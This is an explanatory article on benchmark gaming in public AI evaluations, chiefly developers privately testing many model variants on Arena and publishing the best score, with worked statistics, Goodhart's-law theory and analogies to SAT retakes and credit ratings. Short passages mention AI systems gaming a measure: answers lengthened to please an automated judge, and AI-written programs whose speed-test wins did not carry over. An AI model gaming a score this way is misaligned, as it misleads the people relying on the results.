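# Benchmark gaming and repeated private testing in public AI evaluations

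## What public AI evaluations measure and who uses the scores

In a public AI evaluation, an organiser tests AI models from many companies and publishes the results, usually as a ranking. Developers, the companies and groups that build the models, care about their places because customers, investors and journalists read the rankings. Benchmark gaming means raising a score without improving the model to the same degree. A developer can do this without cheating on any single test, by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the result it likes best.

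### Test sets and votes

Many public evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as "the share of programs that run correctly". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the underlying method as one simple trick, which is to split the data, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The trick fails if the test questions get into the training data, since a model can then reproduce answers it has already seen. Some organisers therefore use a hidden test set, whose questions they keep from developers, although developers may still see their scores on it.

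LiveBench is a current benchmark whose organisers rewrite the questions from time to time so that memorised answers are of little use. Its "Coding Average" combines code-writing and code-completion tasks. In late August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest Coding Average, at 85.99, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

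Arena, which began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, has users judge models' answers instead of checking them against an answer key. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena uses the votes to produce a leaderboard, a term for any public ranking of models, including rankings by benchmark score. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first on Arena's overall list with 1507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 (±4), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The column notes that the points reflect users' preferences and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

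### From a score to performance

A benchmark score is useful as an estimate of how a model would do on tasks beyond those in the test set, such as other problems the organiser could have set or the code a customer will need next month. Validity is the strength of the inference from the score to performance on those tasks.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes the idea of validity from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important aspects of an ability, predictive validity that the score forecasts later performance, and criterion validity that the result agrees with other tests of similar things. A benchmark can have one kind without another. For example, scores on a set of short programming puzzles may agree very well with scores on similar sets but be a poor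 guide to how a model would handle a bank's million lines of old code. A commentary in Fortune (2025) made a similar complaint on behalf of business buyers, arguing that celebrated scores in abstract maths and graduate-level reasoning rarely reflect what a company needs.

One part of the inference is ordinary statistics. If the tasks are a random sample from the wider population, a model's pass rate will miss its true rate by some amount through luck in which tasks came up. The standard error gives the typical size of that miss. For a pass rate p on n tasks it is

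√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves 79% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a now-retired benchmark of software repair, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75.4% to 82.6%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If a hundred of them come from the same piece of software, a model that solves one is more likely to solve the others, and the real error is larger.

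Now suppose a rival scores 81% on the same 500 tasks. Because both models faced the same tasks, some of the luck cancels, and the lead depends only on the tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails. Say the rival solves 40 that the first model fails and fails 30 that the first model solves. The lead is 10 tasks, or 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is weak evidence that the rival is better at all. Leads of this kind are common. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that in 12 of them the data could not reliably separate the top model from at least one other.

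Standard error reflects only sampling error. A benchmark with 50,000 tasks would have a tiny standard error but poor validity if the tasks didn't test the ability it was meant to measure.

### How votes become Arena scores

Averaging each model's wins would be unfair on Arena, since some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that sports statisticians also use. Each AI model i has a strength sᵢ, a positive number, and the chance that i beats j is

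sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The computer calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in 60% of votes, A's strength is 1.5 times B's. If B beats C in two-thirds of votes, B's strength is twice C's. A is then three times as strong as C, and the method predicts that A would beat C in 75% of votes, even if no votes have compared them directly.

Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Claude Fable 5's 2-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in September 2026 means it would win about 50.3% of the votes between them, excluding ties. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, twelfth on the same list with 1489 points, would still win more than 47% against the leader, so users would have a hard time noticing the order of the top dozen models.

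The number of votes matters here, just as the number of tasks matters on a benchmark. As of April 2026, Arena lists a model only when its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes and typically more (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a 95% margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, while the top ten models in September were all within 15 points of each other.

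Those margins are valid only if the method's assumptions hold. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Arena, sets out several of them. Sampling must be unbiased, meaning that the votes used in the calculation are representative of how each model does. Comparisons must be connected, so that a chain of contests links every model to every other. Otherwise the models would fall into separate groups, and the votes would not determine how one group's scores relate to another's. The method also places all models on a single scale of strength, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C.

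Giving each model one strength for the whole period also makes sense only if the model behind the name, the voters and the kinds of request stay much the same. Suppose Arena's visitors asked mostly for recipes in spring and mostly for code in autumn. A model that left in summer would have been scored mostly on recipes, so its score would not be comparable with that of a model that joined in autumn.

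Arena reweights the votes to correct for showing some pairs of models more often than others. Reweighting cannot correct for developers choosing which private results to make public, and Singh and colleagues found that developers did this on Arena.

### Who acts on the scores

Benchmark results influenced AI funding long before chatbots. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped cause a long funding shortage. A neural network's clear win in 2012 on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, helped end it.

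The best data on today's buyers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms can switch models by changing a line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) links weekly sales there to a measure of capability built from independent benchmark scores. An advantage of one standard deviation in capability was associated with about fifteen times the share of usage. By the same estimate, an advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation would be associated with a share roughly 30% larger. But a leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks, and most of the lost share went to newer models from rival developers. A developer therefore has a few weeks to earn money from its lead before it needs another release that looks good at launch.

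Those figures don't isolate the value of a leaderboard place, because the models also differ in real quality, which buyers can discover by trying them. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models. Other users seem to rely less on rankings. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. They chose models mostly on the advice of colleagues. The sample is very small, but it is plausible that rankings help people shortlist models and other factors decide the final choice.

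Investors have less opportunity to try the product on their own work, and share prices in the summer of 2026 showed what may be at stake for them. The Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June. Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that on 22 June Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42% in a morning and its market value passed HK$1 trillion (US$128 billion). The article noted that the model stood second on Arena's list for front-end web development. Less than four weeks later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which went straight to the top of that list, according to the mid-July edition of IT之家's weekly column *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Between the market closes of 15 and 17 July, Zhipu lost 35.1% of its value and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 17.1%.

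It is unclear how much of this the rankings caused. In June investors also had other news to trade on, including American limits on foreign access to Claude Fable 5, which 财联社's *港股人工智能表现居前 智谱盘中涨超40%市值破万亿港元* (2026) mentioned alongside Zhipu's benchmark results. The July figures come from Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which calls them descriptive and lists an earnings season, a fall in semiconductor shares and fighting between the US and Iran in the same days. But Taboga also points out that shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which build models but have other large businesses, barely moved. The exposed companies had little to sell except a model near the frontier, and Taboga writes that "benchmarks are what markets observe" when outsiders judge such a company.

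Some prediction contracts pay out on rank alone. The exchange Kalshi offers one on whose model will lead LiveBench's Coding Average at the end of 2026. A similar Polymarket contract, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, pays on first place on Arena, whether the lead is 50 points or far inside the margin of error. If two companies have exactly the same score, the alphabetical order of their names decides the winner.

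Journalists report model rankings every week, often without giving the margins. Regulators also use scores. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding which general-purpose models are capable enough to count as a systemic risk.

The organisers also have a financial stake. Arena sells an evaluation service to customers that include the developers whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that revenue from the service had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

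### Choosing which model to release

A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text and other data, which is expensive. Engineers then use examples and feedback to shape it into a useful assistant, in a shorter stage called post-training. They run this stage many times with different mixtures of data and different settings, and each run produces a slightly different model. The developer discards the weak ones after internal tests and is usually left with a handful of variants, any of which it could release under the same name.

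Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the developer Cohere, write that a project usually ends with several variants that perform at a similar level overall, though one may be better at mathematics and another at conversation. Cohere had two finalists for its image-reading model Aya Vision 32B, each slightly ahead on different benchmarks. Choosing one such candidate means giving up some of the other's strengths, and a developer may choose the one it does because of a clear lead on a leaderboard like Arena.

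Arena lets developers measure user preferences before releasing a model. They may enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, including several variants at once. Arena collects votes on each until its rating stabilises or the developer withdraws it, then shares the results privately with the developer. Asking users which variant they prefer is ordinary product research. But each private score has the same sampling error as a public one, and the developer picks its model after seeing all the scores.

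## How gaming by repeated testing differs from Goodhart's law

Critics of AI benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart wrote that a pattern observed in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Singh and colleagues cite both versions in their audit of Arena.

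Goodhart's law concerns the link between a score and the quality it is meant to measure. But badly inflated scores can still rank models in the right order, while even slight inflation can put them in the wrong order, and an organiser needs different remedies for each case.

### Shared and unequal distortion

Suppose two models have true levels of 70 and 71. Both developers train on practice questions that resemble the test, which adds 5 points to each score, so the published scores are 75 and 76. Both scores are too high, but the better model is still ahead. This is a shared distortion, an error that raises all competitors' scores equally.

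Suppose the weaker model's developer also tested twenty variants in private and published the best result, which added another 3 points. The weaker model now leads 78 to 76. This unequal distortion reverses the order whenever the weaker model's extra gain is larger than the true gap, so a small advantage is enough when the leaders are close. Knowing the average inflation, 6.5 points here, doesn't help, because subtracting it from both scores gives 71.5 and 69.5, which are still in the wrong order.

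A shared distortion can also do harm. A regulator with a threshold of 73 would wrongly count both models as above it. If the scale stops at 100, models with true levels of 97 and 98 would both score 100, and their scores would not show which is better. Still, the ranking often changes little. When researchers re-tested older image classifiers on newly collected photographs, the scores were lower but the order was much the same.

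Developers on Arena differed greatly in how much private testing they did. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Cohere had tested none before the study began.

### The four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that people tend to lump together.

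Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score is true quality plus random error, so picking the highest score also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose true quality and luck each vary across a model's variants along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A variant that scores 4 points above average will then typically be only 2 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can supply the correction, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both seem right, because an organiser can work out how much of a high score is probably luck but can't tell which of the high scorers was lucky.

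El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, and that long tails, where very large gaps are more common, favour the strong version.

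Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. On a coding benchmark, pass rates might track usefulness well between 20% and 60%. Above 95%, most of the remaining tasks might have faulty answer checks, so passing them would not indicate a more useful model.

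In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score by changing a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, so an automated judge may learn to favour length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that selecting answers by that judge's scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. The standard example, which may be a legend, comes from colonial India, where British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

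Benchmark gaming looks most like the cobra story, with the developer as the breeder. But Manheim and Garrabrant's models mostly involve one regulator, one goal and one metric, with no ranking of competitors. If every developer tests the same number of equally noisy variants, luck inflates their best scores by the same amount on average. If every developer lengthens its model's answers to get higher scores from the judge, they may all gain equally. Deliberate cheating also leaves the ranking unchanged if every developer is equally good at it. To find out who gains, an organiser needs other facts, such as how many private tests each developer ran and what it learned from them.

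### Three parts of the gain

Repeated testing can raise a published score through luck in the sample, fit to the test's particular content, and fit to what the test rewards.

Luck is the simplest way that repeated testing inflates a score. Twenty equally good variants will get different scores because each is judged by different voters or on different questions, and the best score will usually be above the true level. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of variants and the noise in each score. Scoring the winner again on fresh votes or newly drawn questions removes it, since there is no reason for the good luck to repeat.

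Fit to content arises when a developer repeatedly gets scores on the same questions and tunes its model to them, perhaps without ever seeing the questions. Collecting new votes on the same requests would not remove the resulting gain in score, and neither would drawing again from a pool of questions that earlier variants had already answered. The organiser needs questions that no developer or model has met before. Fit to content can arise without bad intent. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), AI models wrote programs for speed tests without being told to game them, yet 16 of their 53 wins failed to carry over to a configuration outside the search.

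Gains from fitting what the test rewards are harder to remove. Suppose Arena's visitors like confident answers with headings and a friendly tone. A developer that tests twenty variants will probably find one that suits this taste well. That variant will keep winning on new votes and new requests, because the visitors' taste hasn't changed. The gain disappears only if the organiser changes what the test measures, for example by adjusting for style, recruiting different judges or checking whether the answers are correct.

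Whether that gain is a distortion depends on who is using the score. A company choosing a chatbot for the general public may want the variant that visitors prefer, but the same gain would mislead a bank choosing a coding assistant. Visitors' approval is an imperfect measure of a good answer, so under Goodhart's law, developers who pursue it hard enough will raise approval more than they improve the answers. Gaming by repeated testing makes this distortion unequal, because it lets some developers pursue approval further than others.

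Suppose 1.5 of the weaker model's 3 extra points came from luck, 0.7 from fit to content and 0.8 from fit to what the test rewards, while the rival's developer tested only once. For simplicity, the shared 5 points stay in both scores throughout.

| What the organiser does | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes the original scores | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Collects fresh votes on the old requests | 76.5 | 76.0 |
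| Also uses requests that nobody has met before | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Also stops rewarding the favoured style | 75.0 | 76.0 |

Collecting fresh votes alone leaves the weaker model in first place, but testing on unseen requests corrects the ranking. If 2 of the 3 points came from the visitors' taste, however, the weaker model would still lead by 77 to 76 on entirely new requests.

### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

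*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents an economic theory of unequal distortion in which people differ in two ways. One is their "natural action", which is what they would do if they had no reason to impress anyone. On a leaderboard, this corresponds roughly to the quality of a developer's model. The other is gaming ability, which determines how easily they can raise the result. In slides titled *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik say gaming ability can represent skill at manipulation, the private gain from a better outcome, or willingness to cheat.

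In the simplest version of the model,

score = quality + m × β × gaming ability

where β is how strongly rewards depend on the score and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. Set m to 1. Give the stronger model a quality of 71 and its developer no gaming ability, and give the weaker model a quality of 70 and its developer a gaming ability of 3. At β = 0.2 the scores are 71 and 70.6, in the right order. At β = 1 they are 71 and 73. The order flips once β passes one-third, although neither model has changed.

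Across a whole population, scores gradually reveal less about quality and more about gaming ability as the stakes rise. If quality and gaming ability have equal variance and are independent, and m is 1, quality accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of the variance in scores. That share is 80% at β = 0.5, 50% at β = 1 and 20% at β = 2.

None of this would happen if everyone had the same gaming ability. Every score would then rise by the same amount, and an observer who knew the theoretical model could still work out quality exactly. The theory therefore applies only to unequal distortion.

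*Muddled Information* also shows that revealing people's actions to additional observers can worsen the information that existing observers get. By that reasoning, investors and prediction-market traders who act on Arena's ranking may make it a worse guide for software buyers, because they increase the reward for gaming it.

### Giving the score less weight

If relying more heavily on a score causes more gaming, relying on it less might help. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) works out how much less. In its model, a decision-maker, such as a search engine that ranks websites, chooses how much weight β to put on the data. The websites see this rule and respond to it.

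A naive designer looks at data from before anyone was gaming, finds that they track quality one for one, and sets β to 1. Gaming begins and the rule no longer works, so the designer collects new data and lowers β. Gaming falls somewhat, and the designer adjusts again until the rule is the best response to the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point, and they prove that a designer who can commit to a rule in advance should go lower still. With m = 1 and with quality and gaming ability varying equally and independently, their formulas give these values:

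| Rule | Weight on the score | Average squared error (variance of quality = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The naive rule does no better than ignoring the score. Giving the score less weight than the fixed point does reduces error further. The fixed-point rule already makes the best use of its data, so a small cut in weight barely hurts accuracy directly, and the resulting drop in gaming more than makes up for it. Error falls by only about 9% in this example, but it can fall much more when the best gamers tend to have the lowest quality.

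This advice is hard to apply to a leaderboard. Multiplying every score by 0.6 leaves the order unchanged, so an organiser with one score per model can't follow the advice by shrinking the scores. Readers could react less strongly to the scores, but a single buyer has little reason to. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank or college likewise puts itself at a disadvantage if it underuses the available information while its competitors use it fully.

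An organiser with several measures can also adjust how much each one counts. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) analyses an intermediary that combines many features into one score. It finds that the most accurate rule underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others to keep the score right on average. Frankel and Kartik give the example of credit scoring, where the length of a credit history should get relatively more weight than current borrowing if it is harder to manipulate. On an AI leaderboard, results on unseen questions could get more weight than votes from a system that allows unlimited private tests.

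Some assumptions in Frankel and Kartik's model fit AI developers reasonably well, since developers know the rules, have a lot to gain, and differ in how much they can spend on a test. But gaming ability is a fixed trait in the model, whereas a leaderboard's organiser partly determines it by deciding who gets private tests and how many. Setting equal limits would directly reduce the differences in gaming ability, which the designer in the model can't do. The model also leaves out luck, so it doesn't cover the gain from picking the best of many noisy scores.

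The effect of money is less clear. Rich developers probably have better models and more capacity for gaming, and in the theory a positive correlation between model quality and gaming capacity reduces the harm. But that correlation does little to reduce the harm when two rich developers are closely matched and one tested far more variants.

Ranking also changes the incentives. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) find that making a metric less gameable doesn't always reduce gaming. When evaluations set prices, a partial fix can increase gaming if gaming accounts for most of the variation in the metric, because the market's trust in the metric rises faster than the metric's exposure to gaming falls. When a fixed number of places are awarded by rank, a partial fix never increases gaming. AI leaderboards involve both kinds of reward. The Polymarket contract on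 first place pays purely by rank, while customers and investors may respond to the size of the lead. Partly fixing a badly gamed leaderboard could therefore increase gaming.

### Evidence from exams

The theory also assumes that gaming is pure waste, but Brazil's ENEM exam gives a reason to doubt that. The ENEM began as a test of school quality, with little at stake for students. Federal universities switched to it for admissions between 2009 and 2017, at different times in different states, so similar students took the same exam with very different stakes. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) used those differences in timing to measure the effect of higher stakes.

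The higher stakes widened the gap between private-school and public-school students by about 10%, as one would expect if richer families buy more preparation. But the scores also predicted college outcomes better, with their correlation with staying in college and graduating rising by roughly 10–30%, depending on the outcome. Private-school students had improved on a broad range of skills, especially those that mattered later in college. The ability to game the test apparently included qualities that universities want, such as a capacity to learn.

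Frankel and Kartik allow for this possibility. If the designer values gaming ability as well as quality, their advice reverses once gaming ability gets enough of the weight (about 38% when m is 1 and the two traits are uncorrelated). An AI developer that prepares for a coding benchmark by making its model a better programmer deserves its higher score, much like the Brazilian students who raised theirs by studying. But a developer that picks the luckiest of twenty near-identical variants gets a higher score without improving its model.

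Retaking the SAT, an American college admissions test, is closer to private testing. *Retaking the SAT* (Vigdor and Clotfelter, 2003) studied applicants to three selective universities at a time when most selective colleges considered only an applicant's highest score. It treated retaking as a search problem, in which an applicant weighs the chance of a better score against the cost of another attempt. A bad result does no harm under a highest-score rule, so applicants who can retake the test at low cost have good reason to keep going.

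In The American Prospect's *College Try*, Vigdor reports that the typical applicant in the study took the test two or three times and only 15% stopped after one. Among people with the same first score, those from richer and better-educated families were more likely to try again. Retakers' scores tended to rise because some had been unlucky the first time, some were now more familiar with the test, and some had learned more. A college would want to reward only the learning, but the highest score reflected all three.

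Vigdor recommended using the average of all scores or the most recent one, so that a retake carries some risk. Most law schools at the time averaged applicants' LSAT scores, and law applicants retook their test much less often than school leavers did. This at most suggests that averaging discourages retakes, since the two groups differ in many ways.

Admissions instead moved towards letting applicants report only their best scores. According to *Best vs. All* (2021), the SAT began letting applicants choose which scores to send in 2008. In 2020, the ACT allowed students to retake single sections and planned to include their best result on each section in every score report. Many universities also stopped requiring applicants to report all their scores, partly to compete for students. Evaluation organisers who depend on developers' cooperation may face similar pressure.

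There is also a case for making retake rates more equal. *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* compared students who just missed a multiple of 100 with those who just reached it, because the first group is noticeably more likely to retake the test. It found that retaking substantially raised scores and increased enrolment at four-year colleges, particularly for low-income and minority students. Only half of all SAT-takers retook the test, and equal retake rates could close up to 10% of the income gap in enrolment and up to 7% of the race gap. If everyone retook the test equally often, luck would still inflate the highest scores, but it would do so much more evenly across students.

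### Shopping for credit ratings

A bond issuer can privately get ratings from several agencies and publish only the best one, without changing the bond. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled a market in which every agency's rating is correct on average but the published ratings are too high.

Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high or one notch too low, independently of the others. An issuer that asks one agency gets the right rating on average. An issuer that picks the higher of two ratings gets one that is half a notch too high on average, and picking the highest of three raises this to three-quarters of a notch. If the agencies' errors were only a tenth of a notch, picking the higher of two ratings would gain the issuer only a twentieth of a notch on average.

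Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that ratings shopping becomes attractive when assets are complex enough for rating agencies to disagree, and that more competition among agencies worsens the bias. By analogy, AI developers gain most from selective disclosure when evaluations are noisy, and each new leaderboard gives them another result to advertise or ignore.

The investors in their model take published ratings at face value. More suspicious investors could lower every rating by the same amount, but that would penalize issuers that did not shop for ratings. In the two-agency example, subtracting half a notch from every rating corrects the shoppers' ratings on average, but an issuer that sought only one rating ends up with one that is half a notch too low. To treat both fairly, investors would need to know how many ratings each issuer had asked for.

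## How much a score rises when the best of many private tests is published

To correct an AI leaderboard for private testing, an organiser needs to know how many variants each developer tested, how noisy each private score was and how much the variants really differed. With those three numbers, the organiser can roughly estimate how much a score rises when a developer publishes only its best result, and how much of that rise is luck.

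### A formula for the best of N tests

Suppose a developer tests N variants of a model. Each variant's score has three parts:

score = μ + d + e

A variant's true level is the score it would get with unlimited votes. Its measured score is μ + d + e, where μ is the average true level of the developer's variants, d is the difference between this variant's true level and that average, and e is sampling error. If d and e are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations s_v and s_e, the scores vary around μ with a standard deviation of √(s_v² + s_e²).

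The developer publishes the highest score. Its distance above μ depends on m_N, the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

expected rise = m_N × √(s_v² + s_e²)

The value of m_N is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. These values can be checked in a spreadsheet by drawing N standard normal random numbers thousands of times and averaging the largest from each set. Papers often use the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high at these sizes. It gives 2.45 for 20 draws and 2.80 for 50.

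Some of the rise is real, since better variants are more likely to win. The real share is

s_v² / (s_v² + s_e²)

When true quality and luck vary equally, on average half of a variant's lead over the mean score reflects true quality. This also holds for the winner, because winning adds no information about a variant beyond its score. The rest of the rise is the winner's curse, the amount by which the published score overstates the winner's true level.

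On Arena's scale, a score based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points. In 2025 LMArena, as Arena was then called, usually waited for 3,000 votes before treating a public model's rank as settled. With 3,000 votes, s_e is 6.3 points. If a developer tests 20 variants whose true levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 6.3²), or 11.8 points, and the expected rise is 1.87 × 11.8, or about 22 points. The real share is 100/139.7, or 72%, so about 16 points are real and 6 are luck. If the variants average 1200, the developer will typically publish a score of 1222 for a model whose true level is 1216.

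| Variants tested | Rise if all are identical (all luck) | Rise if s_v = 10 | Real part | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| 27 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 7.6 |

Luck adds less to the winner's score when the variants differ in true quality. With 20 identical variants, the winner depends only on luck, which adds 11.8 points. With s_v at 10, the winner also depends on true quality, and luck adds 6.3 points even though the total rise nearly doubles.

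Most of the rise comes from the first few tests. In the table's s_v = 10 column, a developer that tests ten variants gains 18 points over one that tests only one, and a developer that tests 27 gains just 5 more. Cutting the heaviest tester from 27 variants to ten would therefore reduce its advantage over a rival that tests once by only 5 points.

### Applying the formula

An organiser that holds every private score can estimate s_v directly. If 20 variants' scores have a standard deviation of 11.8 points, their variance is about 139. Subtracting the sampling error variance of about 40 (6.3²) leaves 99, so s_v is about 10. The organiser can then move the winner's score 28% of the way towards the variants' average.

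Outsiders usually know only the winning variant's score. If they also learn how many variants the developer tested and how many votes each received, they can at least calculate the most that luck would add to that score on average. This upper limit is m_N × s_e, the average gain when the variants are identical.

The actual rise can be smaller or larger than the formula's estimate. A developer that also considers cost, safety and its own test results will sometimes publish a variant other than the top scorer, which reduces the expected rise. If some variants have far fewer votes than others, their scores are noisier, and one of them is more likely to come first by luck. The formula also covers only variants that exist when testing begins, so a developer that builds new ones in response to earlier scores can gain more.

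On a benchmark with a fixed test set, all the variants face the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together and gives none of them an advantage, so only the errors that differ between variants help to pick a winner. If ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors, the luck for otherwise identical variants is

m_N × s_e × √(1 − ρ)

If 20 variants of a model each solve about 79% of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If their errors were independent, the best score would overstate that variant's true level by 3.4 points on average. But variants of one model tend to pass and fail the same tasks, and a correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve the overstatement to 1.7 points.

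*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this inflation in systems that try several candidates and report the best one's score on the same data used to pick it. The reported score was 1.5 percentage points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. This 2.7-fold increase almost exactly matches the ratio of m_50 to m_3, while √(2 ln N) would predict only a 1.9-fold increase. By these figures, a system that tried 50 candidates would appear about 2.5 points better than an equally good system that tried three. Repeatedly splitting the data, with one part used to pick the winner and another to score it, brought the bias close to zero.

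### Private testing on Arena in early 2025

The best-known evidence about private testing on a public leaderboard comes from Singh and colleagues. Their audit covered 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removed private tests from the records it released, so to find them, the team ran a script that visited Arena about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes after a model reveals its identity, so the 5,864 visits did not affect the scores.

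The script found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for models that read images. The script found none from academic labs.

The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and 14 of the anonymous models gave no usable answer. The three months also included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release, so other developers may have tested fewer models only because they had less to release. Llama 4 was also a family of models, so Meta may not have been choosing a single model from all 27.

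One of Meta's models later reached second place on the public leaderboard. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out at the time that it was not the version Meta released to the public. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that Arena had issued "a pseudo-apology" for letting this happen.

Singh and colleagues could see that private variants existed but couldn't see their scores, so they used a simulation to estimate the gain from publishing the best one. They gave a family of variants an average true level of 1200, generated votes, fitted the Bradley-Terry model and recorded the best score. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points above the baseline.

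Readers still quote a much larger figure from the paper. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, the original version showed a gain of 100 points from 20 variants and drew scores from a bell curve without simulating any votes. A summary box in the revised paper still gives a gain of roughly 100 points, and for just ten variants. The figure of 50 points for 20 variants stands, because the revised main text and the appendix agree on it. The summary box's number cannot be right for the same simulation, since ten variants cannot gain more on average than 20 with the same spread.

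The simulated gain of 50 points implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points (50 divided by 1.87). If each variant had 3,000 votes, sampling error would account for little of that spread, and the standard deviation of the true levels would be about 26. About 47 of the 50 points would then come from real differences between variants and only 3 from luck. The size of the simulated gain therefore depends almost entirely on how different the variants were assumed to be.

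### The two pairs of Aya Vision models

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names, without telling Arena they were the same model. They also submitted Cohere's two finalists for Aya Vision 32B.

| Pair | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Other models in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
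| Identical 8B models | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different 32B models | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical models is due to chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points and roughly 1,000 votes. The gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 15 points, so identical models will differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Publishing the higher of the two scores would gain a developer 6 points on average.

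For the 32B pair, the standard error of the gap is about 17 points. Two equally good models would score 38 or more points apart only about 3% of the time. The 32B models therefore probably did differ, but a 95% interval for the size of the difference runs from about 4 to 72 points. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of what the models obtained. If they had several scores to choose from, picking the extremes would have inflated the 38-point gap.

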